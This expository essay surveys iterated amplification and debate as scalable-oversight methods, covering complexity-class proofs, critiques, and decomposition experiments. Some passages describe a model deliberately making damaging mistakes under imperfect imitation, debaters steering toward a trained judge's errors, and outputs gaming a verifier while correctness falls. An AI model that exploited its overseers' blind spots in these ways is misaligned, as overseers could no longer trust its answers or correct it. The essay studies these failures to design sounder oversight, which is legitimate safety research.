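Many questions also have no single correct way to word the answer for a majority to agree on. Christiano, who calls this kind of repair reliability amplification, gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If each copy picks an answer at random, hardly any two will agree. He therefore suggests letting the copies discuss their proposals and vote for every one they approve of. This works only if sound copies can recognise a good proposal, and if a faulty copy isn't much better at persuasion than the others.

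The calculation also assumes that mistakes are accidental. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, asks how quickly the guarantees fail when imitation is imperfect. A slightly less intelligent copy of a trustworthy person may be harmless, but a copy that merely passes for that person could hide anything people can't detect, and could make a mistake deliberately when it would do the most damage. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is not plausible. He hopes that the amplified system, which should be smarter than the model it is training, can inspect that model and catch bad behaviour, though he describes this as a hard problem in its own right.

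### Polynomial depth gives PSPACE

If we ignore errors, amplification has a theoretical reach like that of debate. Irving and colleagues point out that PSPACE is both the class of questions that a game of polynomial length can settle, which matches debate, and the class that recursion of polynomial depth can settle, which matches amplification.

In a game with a limit on the number of turns, H can find out whether the player to move can force a win by asking X the same question about the position after each legal move. The answer is yes if the opponent can't force a win from at least one of those positions. The tree of questions is as deep as the game is long, and H does only a moderate amount of work at each node. With polynomial depth and questions of polynomial length, amplification can't reach beyond PSPACE, for the same reason that debate can't.

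### Exponential depth gives EXP

Evan Hubinger obtained larger classes by allowing much deeper trees. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), he assumes the human can do any polynomial-time computation and can consult the model at any point. He also assumes the model is optimal, which here means it answers every question exactly as the human would with the model's help. A method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answers.

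Hubinger distinguishes two forms of HCH. In weak HCH, the people exchange ordinary text, which has to be short enough for a polynomial-time human to read and write. In strong HCH, a message may also contain pointers to other text of any length.

His first proof shows that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In the earlier example of the computer with 1,000 bits of memory, H receives a complete copy of the memory, works out the program's next step, and asks X for the program's final answer from there. If the program stops at the next step, H knows the answer. If X is right whenever ten steps remain, H is right when eleven remain, and so on back to the start.

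The argument is sound, but the chain of questions can be 2^1,000 levels deep. H could instead ask X about each half of the calculation in turn, much as the debaters halved it, and the tree would be only about 1,000 levels deep. Solving PSPACE problems therefore doesn't require the exponential depth of Hubinger's proof.

A few days later, Hubinger extended the result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. A program that runs for exponential time may also fill an exponential amount of memory, which no polynomial message can hold. H therefore asks about one cell at a time. The model of a computer here is a Turing machine, which has a long tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one cell per step. H needs two kinds of question:

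- After step *i*, what state is the machine in, and what symbol is under its head?
- After step *i*, what symbol is *j* cells away from the head?

The answer to either question depends on only a few answers about step *i* − 1. The questions stay short even though the tape is enormous, because H can write *i* and *j* in polynomially many digits even when they are exponentially large. A trillion, for example, takes only thirteen digits.

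The published proof contains two slips, both easy to repair. It starts the machine on an empty tape, but the tape should contain the question. And if H asks about the cell that the head has just left, the proof returns the old symbol instead of the one the machine wrote there. H knows the machine's state and the old symbol, so H can work out the new one.

With these repairs the conclusion holds, and weak HCH can't reach any further as long as every chain of subquestions ends. There are only exponentially many questions of polynomial length, so a computer could tabulate all the answers in exponential time.

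In strong HCH, H can represent the tape by pointers, look only at the cell under the head, and pass the rest along unread. The tape can then grow without limit, and Hubinger shows that strong HCH accesses R, the class of all yes-or-no questions that some program will always answer eventually. The pointers also remove the 2^N limit on conjunctions, because a copy of H no longer has to read a feature's full number to send another copy to look at it. But H must be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the text behind a pointer.

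| Version of amplification | Messages | Depth of the tree | Class reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy by Irving and colleagues | polynomial | polynomial | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH, whole memory in each message | polynomial | up to exponential | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH, one cell per question | polynomial | up to exponential | EXP |
| Strong HCH | pointers to text of any length | any finite depth | R |

In this table, amplification reaches a larger class than debate because it is allowed more depth. The theorem for debate allows only polynomially many steps, and amplification with polynomial depth reaches exactly the same class, PSPACE. So although EXP contains PSPACE, the table doesn't show that amplification is stronger than debate. Nobody knows how to shorten the EXP recursion to polynomial depth, and a general way of doing so would prove that EXP and PSPACE are equal, which few theorists expect.

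If each training round adds one level, reaching that depth for a program that runs for 2^50 steps would take about 1.1 quadrillion rounds. An error at any step could spoil the result, so δ would have to be below one in a quadrillion.

### What a proof about perfect models is worth

Hubinger's proofs describe a model that has already reached the optimum, and don't show that training would get there. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* thought this undermined any safety argument based on the optimum. If no physical machine can solve problems outside P, and an optimal model would solve such problems, then nobody can build an optimal model, and an argument that the optimal model is safe doesn't apply to any machine people could train.

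Another commenter replied that models in practice won't be optimal, but that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful. He trusts a learning algorithm more if it has a proof of convergence under ideal conditions, even though nobody meets those conditions. He also thought people shouldn't take the complexity classes literally, because a person can solve a small puzzle of an NP-complete type but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

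Both points seem right. The proofs show that short messages don't by themselves stop a team of limited people from carrying out a very large computation. They don't show how a partly trained model behaves, and the error calculation suggests that small departures from the optimum can matter a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda in *Computational Complexity Theory* still includes the question of how to bound the errors of such methods.

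### Obstructions

The proofs also assume that H knows a program for answering the question. For most questions people care about, nobody has such a program, and it's unclear whether short contributions from many people could add up to an answer.

Christiano studies this through what he calls obstructions. An obstruction divides the models that training could produce into a weaker group and a stronger group, such that amplifying a weaker model never gives a system as good as any model in the stronger group. Each new model is at best as good as the amplified system it learned from, so if iterated amplification starts with a model in the weaker group, it can't reach the stronger group in any number of rounds.

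He gives an example of a certain obstruction. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function that turns any string of bits into a yes or a no. The only way to learn the function's value for a string is to read the string to the person at one bit per second and hear the answer. If each copy of the person works for one day, it can respond to strings of up to 86,400 bits. No copy has time to hear a longer string, and the answers for shorter strings give no information about it, so even a million copies working together could not find the answer for a string of 86,401 bits.

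How much this matters depends on what the function represents. If it is noise, nobody needs it. If it contains details of what the person values, Christiano thinks a system could still have enough information to avoid terrible outcomes and keep people in control while it learned the rest. The worst case is a function that helps a person make accurate predictions, because an amplified system would then lack a useful ability and might lose out to AI systems trained less carefully.

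The conjunction does not obstruct amplification in this way, as long as each copy can read the number of the feature it has to check, because a question about twice as many features as the previous model can handle always splits into two questions that model can answer.

### Knowledge that may not split

Yudkowsky thinks an obstruction may keep iterated amplification from reaching much of advanced science. In MIRI's exchange, he imagines people who live for one day. They begin with ordinary arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, but have no time for calculus. He asks whether any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor would let someone use the method without understanding the mathematics.

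He accepts that such people could carry out the steps of a program that invents it. But none of them would know what the whole system was doing, so their good intentions would have no effect on the result.

Christiano replies that he doesn't assume a system is safe whenever its parts are. He thinks danger comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever will win approval. He plans to start with models that don't optimise in these ways and combine them without introducing such optimisation. He also believes even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers if enough of them worked together. But he gives a hard case himself, in which people who have never encountered calculus and have one day each must write a textbook on general relativity. No single author would understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many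 people who still manage to write correct sentences about it.

Skills that people learn through practice raise a different problem. An experienced translator may know at once that a phrase sounds wrong, without being able to give a rule. The translator gained that knowledge over years of reading, and questions about single words may not bring it out. Christiano concedes that amplification can't extract such a skill from a person, but argues that it doesn't have to if the system can learn the skill again from the same sort of data. His argument depends on whether people without the skill could together work out how to learn it. This answer is reasonable when the data still exist, but weaker when the skill came from experiences that nobody recorded.

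Another critic doubted that short-lived workers could share a large body of half-finished thought. A scientist who has only a week might spend all of it absorbing what her predecessors found, and so never add anything. Christiano answers that no one person needs to absorb it all, because different workers can keep track of different conditions that a theory must satisfy. If two lines of work need to inform each other, a worker on one can have the whole of the other repeated as a subquestion. Repeating work this way would be far too slow for real people, but training never runs the whole tree of subquestions.

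He expects this to work for anything people can write down formally, because intuition then only speeds up a calculation they could do step by step. It is less clear how to handle a sudden creative insight. The system could generate a huge number of random ideas and test each one, which replaces the problem of having the idea with the problem of judging it. But a large enough search may also find a bad idea that passes the test.

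Critics also point out that one subproblem that can't be split may block a whole project. Assembly lines show that people can divide some work into small tasks, but a general method has to succeed on every essential part of a problem. The question of whether a large task is decomposable therefore has the same form as the conjunction, since a single failure makes the answer no.

Christiano and colleagues set a lower standard, under which the subanswers only have to improve the final answer a little. A copy of X can consider the transit system as a whole after reading separate estimates of cost and demand, so the subquestions don't have to cover everything. This makes amplification more plausible for questions where partial progress is possible. But if the hard part is a single idea, the other subanswers may not help anyone find it.

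Christiano thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far thinking can be divided up. He hopes to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differ and trying them.

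## What experiments with decomposition and amplification show

Splitting a task into small pieces often lets AI systems do work that they can't do in one go. The results are best when somebody already knows how to split the task and each piece can be checked reliably. There is much less evidence that a model trained by iterated amplification stays accurate through repeated rounds of distillation, or that it ends up better than a model trained directly on the whole task.

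### Five puzzles with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the whole training loop in 2018 on five kinds of puzzle that a computer can generate and solve. One kind asked where a given card ends up after a deck of 64 is shuffled the same way some number of times, up to 63. Another asked for the distance between two points in a network of 64.

A short program replaced the human overseer. To find where a card goes after 13 shuffles, the program asked the model where the card is after six. It then asked where a card in that position goes after six more, and looked up the last shuffle directly. The model trained on the answers assembled this way, without the correct answers to the full puzzles.

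The team compared this with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification learned all five kinds of puzzle almost as fast, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. That means much less work if people have to supply the examples, although real questions would take many more examples than these puzzles.

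Most wrong answers went unchecked, but the program for the network puzzle had a partial safeguard. It compared two candidates for the first step of a route, checked that each was next to the starting point, and kept the one that seemed closer to the destination.

The trained model answered questions without splitting them, so this experiment did include distillation. The hardest shuffling questions need five levels of splitting, compared with twenty for a conjunction of a million features. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, because a program did the splitting.

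### People who see only part of a problem

The research organisation Ought studied decomposition with human participants, in experiments where each person saw only a small part of a problem. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes how far natural tasks can be split as an open question, citing Ought's 2020 work *Evaluating arguments one step at a time*.

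A more recent experiment suggests that it matters who divides the question. Shi and colleagues had Gemini divide each question into subtasks and fill in the answers it was confident about, leaving the rest to a person. Groups of three people were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, they were right 21.8% of the time with help and 36.2% without it. In one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

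### Summaries of whole books

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied decomposition to summarising books, a task with no answer key. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and usually reached a single summary after three rounds of combining.

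People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had worked from, which could itself be a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that judging summaries of whole books directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment, because someone would have had to read each book.

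It also meant that people could approve a faithful summary of a summary that was itself mistaken. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A person judging the next level up could not have noticed the error.

To test the finished system, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of human summaries. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the model's work on any of the subtasks, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text.

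Training at the higher levels helped little, since a model trained only to summarise the opening passages of books and combine those summaries did about as well as one trained on all levels. Wu and colleagues suggest that mistakes from lower levels made the higher ones harder to learn. The model's input also kept changing, because each new version wrote different summaries for the next level.

The researchers didn't distil the system into a model that goes straight from a book to its summary. That would have required a model that could read a whole book, and it would have saved little computation, since most of it goes into the first 200 summaries. They also doubt that splitting suits every book. A growing resentment between two characters may appear only in small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

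### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that errors need not build up in this way if the system corrects them at every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The solution is correct only if every move is correct, so the claim that it is correct is a conjunction with about a million parts.

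The researchers chose the decomposition, which was one move per call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each prompt contained the strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

No judge checked the moves. Instead, the system asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

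(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)^−*s*.

If one reply in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. A task with a trillion steps would need a lead of only five for a 95% chance. The total number of replies needed therefore grows like *s* log *s*, where *s* is the number of steps, which is only slightly faster than the task itself grows.

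Splitting the task into larger pieces costs far more, because a vote works only if several replies agree, and long replies seldom agree on every move. At the same error rate, giving each call 10,000 moves instead of one would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

In the real run, all 1,048,575 moves were correct. This is strong evidence that voting can correct mistakes in a very long chain of steps, as the theory of amplification predicts when mistakes are independent.

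The mistakes were not completely independent. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, and more steps than expected had two wrong replies in the first two rounds. Discarding replies that were too long or had the wrong format reduced this problem. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

The task was also unusually easy to split because the current position contained everything the model needed to know about the past, whereas a detail early in a novel may matter 300 pages later. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle, and the model didn't have to invent the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. They have also tried a version in which models propose ways to split a problem and other models vote on the proposals,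 with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They did not train a model on the results in any of this work.

### Letting the model choose the split

A recursive language model determines how to split its task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text outside the model. The model then wrote code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to further copies of itself or to a smaller model. Failed code produced error messages, but otherwise the pieces went unchecked unless the main model checked them.

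They tested this on two tasks that need nearly all of the text. In one, the model had to classify almost every entry in a long list and combine the results. In the other, it had to consider almost every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Method | GPT-5, entries | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, entries | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
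| Code, but no calls to other models | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 improved with each extra level. Three levels cost an average of $0.39 per question on the pairs task, compared with $0.16 for reading the text directly. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, did worse with two levels than with one. Zhang and colleagues explain that it often made coding mistakes, and that with deeper recursion every copy could make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the main experiments with two other models, also describes unnecessary calls and runaway costs.

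Splitting a problem badly can produce worse results than not splitting it. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% when run as a recursive model, but its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, the recursive model outscored the unaided one in every subject and solved 65.6% overall. Part of the gain therefore came from people who knew how to divide the work.

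Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. Its scores rose by a median of 28%, and it worked more than three times as fast. This training taught the model to split tasks better, much as Christiano and colleagues trained a model to imitate the overseer, but it didn't teach the model to answer without splitting.

### Recognising a good answer

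Some of the work now called amplification doesn't split the task. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had the small model GPT-5.4 nano try each task eight times, and used other model calls to choose the best attempt. The tasks were to fix bugs in real software, and hidden tests determined whether a repair worked.

A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of the bugs, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%. In the selection method, models rejected bad repairs and compared the remaining ones in pairs. This method succeeded on 76.4% of the bugs, so it achieved most of the possible gain over a single attempt.

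Their theory also covers tasks with many steps. If each step fails with probability at most ε, the probability that at least one of *L* steps fails is at most *L*ε. Repeated comparisons reduce ε exponentially, so the number of comparisons per step needs to grow only with log *L* to keep this bound fixed, much like the votes in the Hanoi experiment.

This works only if the comparisons are better than chance. If a model picks the better of two candidates with probability 1/2 + σ, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/σ². With another small model, Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 by showing the selector more of the surrounding code. In theory, that cuts the comparisons needed to about a fifth. In the experiment, the selector achieved 40% of the possible gain, up from 24%.

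If σ is zero, more attempts or comparisons won't help, and if the selector tends to choose bad answers over good ones, repetition makes the results worse. A selector also can't choose a good answer that the model never produces. Sunkaraneni and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged, so they didn't test distillation either.

### Proofs that a program checks

Formal proofs are the clearest example of a long conjunction in which every part is checked. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks each logical step. If it rejects any step, the proof fails.

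In October 2026, Axiom Math completed a proof of this kind for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by its staff wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩扬眉, 2026) reports that an earlier team of 15 people took six years to write a formal proof of just one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem.

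People had done much of the decomposition in advance. The Axiom agents followed the published proof and started from a blueprint that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have put online in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The project divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese news article *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

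The kernel keeps errors from accumulating. Without a check, even a small error rate makes a mistake likely somewhere in a long chain. A separate project at Tsinghua University formalised part of the same classification, and its longest chain of dependent results had 458 levels, as 韩扬眉 reports. If each level had a 1% chance of an unnoticed mistake, a chain of that length would be free of mistakes only 1% of the time. When the kernel rejects every bad step, a mistake only means trying that step again. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each step takes ten attempts on average, however long the proof is.

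Human judgment can't do this job, because a reader who misjudged one line in a thousand would make about 43,000 mistakes over the whole Axiom proof. Even experts reading for errors had missed some in the original. Huxiu (虎嗅网) counts 34 major logical discrepancies, including a false claim in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the original. The theorem was true, and the team proved it another way with help from two mathematicians who know the subject.

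People still have to decide whether the formal definitions mean what mathematicians intend. The Tsinghua system stops for a person's decision in doubtful cases, such as when two classic sources define the same term differently. There are far fewer of these decisions than steps in the proof.

These projects show that a conjunction with millions of parts can be checked when a program can check each part, but not that people could do the same for a contract with a million clauses, where no program can decide whether a clause is fair.

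### Training on the combined answers

In most of the recent successes, the system uses decomposition while answering a question and has to run it again for the next one. Of the experiments above, only the 2018 puzzle experiment tested repeated distillation.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of what happens when each model trains on the previous model's outputs. They gave the first model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a tendency to flatter, and tracked it through the later models. When every round started again from the original model and used enough examples, traits mostly stayed the same or faded. One trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing stronger. With only 30 or 40 examples per round, a few traits grew stronger, usually while the model's writing became less coherent.

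When each round instead continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer that model's outputs to the original model's, traits often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme. This is a reason to restart each round of amplification from the same original model.

But Roe and colleagues measured style and beliefs, not whether answers were correct, and their models didn't use decomposition between rounds. Their experiment couldn't have detected the rare errors that can build up over many rounds and make a long conjunction false.

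There is even less evidence that amplification beats direct training. In the 2018 puzzles, training on correct answers was slightly faster than amplification, as the researchers expected. Wu and colleagues' larger model beat earlier systems on a public test of book summaries, but it had 175 billion parameters and the largest of those systems had 11 billion. They didn't train a model of the same size on judgments of whole books, which would have isolated the effect of decomposition. The recursive and voting systems have been shown to beat single calls to a model, but not a model trained for the whole task with the same resources.

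The comparison is hard to make because amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers. If researchers have an answer key, they can measure the result, but they could also have trained on the key directly. They could avoid this problem by using the key only for scoring. For example, they could train one model on people's judgments of whole informal proofs and another by amplification from judgments of single steps, with the same amount of human time for each. A formal checker could then score both models' proofs.

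## Whether iterating debate reaches harder questions

Repeating debate with a trained judge can settle much larger conjunctions than a single N-step debate, if the judge is reliable. With k levels of N steps each, it can reach 2^(kN) features. Perfect debaters could get the same result from one debate of kN steps, so iteration shortens the debate the judge has to follow but doesn't expand what debate can settle in principle. A trained judge also makes mistakes, and training debaters against it rewards them for finding those mistakes.

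### Using debate as the amplification step

Shah suggested iterated debate in his 2019 exchange with Kovařík. He wasn't troubled that halving fails once K exceeds 2^N, because by then even an exponentially large tree of limited agents couldn't find the answer. If people needed more, he wrote, they could use a whole debate as the amplification step in iterated amplification. He gave no details, but the loop could work like this:

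1. Judge 0 is a person who can follow N steps of a debate and then check one feature.
2. Two models debate many questions before judge 0.
3. Judge 1 is a model that learns to predict, from the question alone, which side would win before judge 0.
4. The debaters take larger questions to judge 1, which follows N steps and then gives a verdict on whatever claim remains.
5. Judge 2 learns to predict those verdicts, and so on. In general, judge k + 1 learns to predict the verdicts of debates before judge k.

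Irving and colleagues had already planned to train a model on human verdicts, because people don't have time to judge every debate. Their model reads the transcript, so it saves human time but can't settle anything the person couldn't. It also doesn't need to be as capable as the debaters, and developers can test it by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. Judge 1's task is harder because it must predict the result without seeing the debate.

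Suppose N is 10. A debate before judge 0 halves a set of 1,024 features ten times and leaves one for the person to check. Once judge 1 has learned to predict these debates, it can determine in one step whether all 1,024 features in a block are true. The next level can therefore start with 1,048,576 features and stop halving when 1,024 remain.

| Level | Claim left after ten halvings | Who settles it | Features in the whole question |
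|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one feature | judge 0 | 2^10 = 1,024 |
| 2 | a block of 1,024 | judge 1 | 2^20 = 1,048,576 |
| 3 | a block of 1,048,576 | judge 2 | 2^30 = 1,073,741,824 |

Reaching a billion features takes two trained judges, whereas ordinary amplification would need thirty rounds of training if the overseer combined two answers at a time.

### Why one long debate would do as well

If everyone plays perfectly, judge 1 gives the same verdict on a block as best play before judge 0 would have produced. So instead of asking judge 1, the debaters could debate for ten more steps and let the person check a feature. If we replace every trained judge this way, three levels of ten steps become one debate of thirty steps, which can settle 2^30 features, the ordinary limit for N = 30.

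Iteration therefore stays within PSPACE as long as everything grows polynomially. With *n*² levels of *n*³ steps each, the equivalent single debate has *n*⁵ steps. Going further requires the questions, the judges or the number of levels to grow faster than any polynomial. For example, judge k could learn whether White can force a win within k moves from a chess position, and each level would add one move. If the board can be arbitrarily large, this reaches EXP, as weak HCH does, but it may take exponentially many levels. An exponentially large judge could also hold a table of every answer, but someone would first have to compute those answers.

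People could also share a long debate without training a judge. In a debate of thirty halvings, one person could follow the first ten and pass the disputed block to a second, who would follow ten more and pass a smaller block to a third. This takes only three times as much human time as one short debate. In amplification without training, people would have to work through more than two billion questions to cover a billion features. Training therefore saves an exponential amount of work in amplification, but only a factor of k in iterated debate. A trained judge is still useful when developers need verdicts on millions of debates.

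The last person in the relay also has to look at the right feature, which is identified by a 30-bit number. If that person can take in only 10 bits, a computer must find and display the feature, and the person must trust the display.

Applying cross-examination again to its own judge doesn't help either, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it can make things worse. A judge who reads 23 bits could then have to read 26.

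### What a trained judge has to learn

Judge 1 can skip ten steps of debate only if it can reach the verdict another way, such as by examining the features itself. If the features are contract clauses and the judge has learned to recognise a bad one, it can read all 1,024 clauses in a block. But judge 2 would have to read a million clauses, or about 50 million words at 50 words each, and judge 3 a billion.

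Another way is to learn a pattern in the answers. AlphaZero did this for Go, and its network can estimate who is winning from the board without playing the game out. Unrelated answers have no pattern to learn. There are 2^1,024 possible lists of 1,024 unrelated yes-or-no answers, so a judge that could give any such list correctly needs at least 1,024 bits of memory. To cover a billion features in blocks of 1,024, judge 1 would have to know about a million unrelated answers. A modern model could easily store them, but somebody would have to supply all of them in training, since none can be inferred from the others.

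A conjunction can also have answers that are easy to store but hard to learn. Suppose at most one of the 1,048,576 blocks contains a false feature. A judge that trains on 10,000 random blocks has a 99% chance of never seeing the bad one, in which case it learns to accept every block. It is wrong about at most one block in a million. But if a false feature exists, the honest debater leads the debate to the block that contains it, the judge accepts that block, and the honest debater loses.

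*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) separates learning a verifier that is right most of the time from learning one that never accepts an error. It cites an earlier proof that, when the examples come from a fixed source, the number needed for the first goal grows with the VC dimension of the possible verifiers, which is the largest number of cases they can label in every possible way. The second goal can require a number of examples proportional to the number of possible verifiers. In the example with one bad block, the VC dimension is only 1 because no two blocks can both be bad, but there are more than a million possible verifiers, one for each place the bad block could be.

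They also find that allowing one more wrong acceptance can prevent any number of wrong rejections. A judge that must never accept the bad block has to reject each block until somebody confirms that it is sound, which could mean a million wrong rejections. A judge that may make one mistake can accept every block until somebody corrects it, then reject only the bad one. Allowing the mistake makes sense if the judge will see many more questions, but not if the mistake decides a debate that matters.

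Training also doesn't avoid the lower bound that Li and colleagues proved for arguments sensitive to small errors. If human judgments follow no pattern, a model can learn about them only by asking people, and those questions count toward the bound too.

### How debaters find the judge's mistakes

Suppose judge 1 is wrong about one block in a thousand. If debates ended on random blocks, this would spoil 0.1% of them. But suppose all the features are true and the dishonest debater answers no. At each halving, he says which half contains the false feature, so in ten steps he can lead the debate to any of 1,024 blocks. He wins if the judge wrongly rejects even one of them and he knows which. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that there is at least one is

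1 − 0.999^1,024 ≈ 64%.

The judge's error rate would have to be about one in 100,000 to bring this figure below 1%. Mistakes may cluster around certain kinds of block, so that some questions contain dozens of blocks the judge would get wrong and others contain none.

Ten rounds of amplification gave almost the same figure. Mistakes in amplification do harm by accident, while a debate usually goes wrong only if the dishonest debater knows where to steer it.

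The dishonest debater has less control in other debates. If one feature is false and he answers yes, the honest debater chooses the halves, and he wins only if the judge is wrong about the one block she chooses. If the two sides make five choices each, he can reach 32 endings against a given opponent, which gives him about a 3% chance of finding one that the judge gets wrong. So the side arguing that all the features are true is again at a disadvantage.

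Debaters can find the judge's mistakes without understanding the judge, because training reinforces whatever wins. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without an opponent, her solutions caused the judge's visible reasoning to shrink from 3,000 words to 500 and become more superficial, even though the judge received no training.

Iteration then passes the mistakes on to the next judge. If the dishonest debater wins 64% of the debates in which everything is true, judge 2 will learn to reject sound claims. Its predictions may match its training data perfectly, so the usual tests of how well it has learned would not detect the problem.

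Engels and colleagues also allow for several stages of oversight and multiply their probabilities of success, because every stage must succeed. Adding a stage can therefore make the whole chain less reliable even when it makes each stage easier. In one of their examples, the first overseer is 500 points behind in general ability and 300 points behind in the oversight game. By their formula, it would succeed 15% of the time in a single stage. With two stages, the gap at each is only 50 points, and the chance of success is 43% per stage and 18% for both. With three, the overseer has a slight advantage at every stage, but the chance that all three succeed falls to 16%.

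### Auditing and retraining the judge

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't detect the judge's mistakes by watching its verdicts during training without other information about what is correct. If a verifier accepts 900 of 1,000 answers, its records look the same whether all 900 are right or 90 of them are wrong. The acceptance rate can also rise while the answers get worse. If the verifier goes from accepting 80% of answers to 84%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 20%, the share of all answers that are correct falls from 72% to 67%.

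They therefore use audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on auditing some answers reversed the decline.

Auditing a trained judge by debate takes fairly little effort. To check judge 1's verdict on a block, developers can run the ten-step debate that the verdict is supposed to predict, with a person as judge. They should choose blocks on which actual debates end, because mistakes are rare among all possible blocks, but if the dishonest debater wins by steering towards them, they will be common among the final blocks of the debates he wins.

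UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes this distinction for human judges. People may correctly answer nearly all the questions they normally receive but still be wrong about most of the strange ones that debaters choose for them. Developers can always run the trained debaters to observe the distribution of questions they choose, but may not know the distribution that people normally receive.

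Developers can then retrain the judge on the mistakes they find, though the debaters will start looking for new ones. Balcan and colleagues prove that the choice of training examples matters. In their proof, a verifier rejects a correct step, and the model it is checking then tries another route, which contains an error that almost never appeared in the verifier's training. A verifier that learns only by copying an expert's verdicts can accept such errors much more often than one that trains on the cases its own verdicts lead to. Judge 1 learns by copying judge 0, so it would have this weakness unless developers also trained it on debates that judge 1 itself had judged.

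The judge should also keep training on tricks from earlier rounds. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes training in alternating rounds, in which the verifier sees examples from the "faithful" and "sneaky" models of every round so far. Each round restarts from the original models, which may keep oddities from building up.

The opponent needs to improve as well. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, using critics that did not train alongside Alice was no better than using no critic.

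### Letting the opponent assume some mistakes

UK AISI also proposes a protocol that tolerates a small fraction ε of wrong human answers. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob may overrule the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of mistakes of that size.

The protocol saves a copy of Bob at the start and has the copy decide whether to overrule each answer, so that Bob can't change his mind about which answers to overrule as the debate goes on. The judge resets the copy after every question and tests it on sample questions to make sure it doesn't overrule too many answers.

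This protects the judge from false claims but makes a true conjunction impossible to establish. If ε is 0.001 and all 1,048,576 features count equally, Bob can overrule the answers about 1,048 of them, and overruling one is enough to defeat the conjunction.

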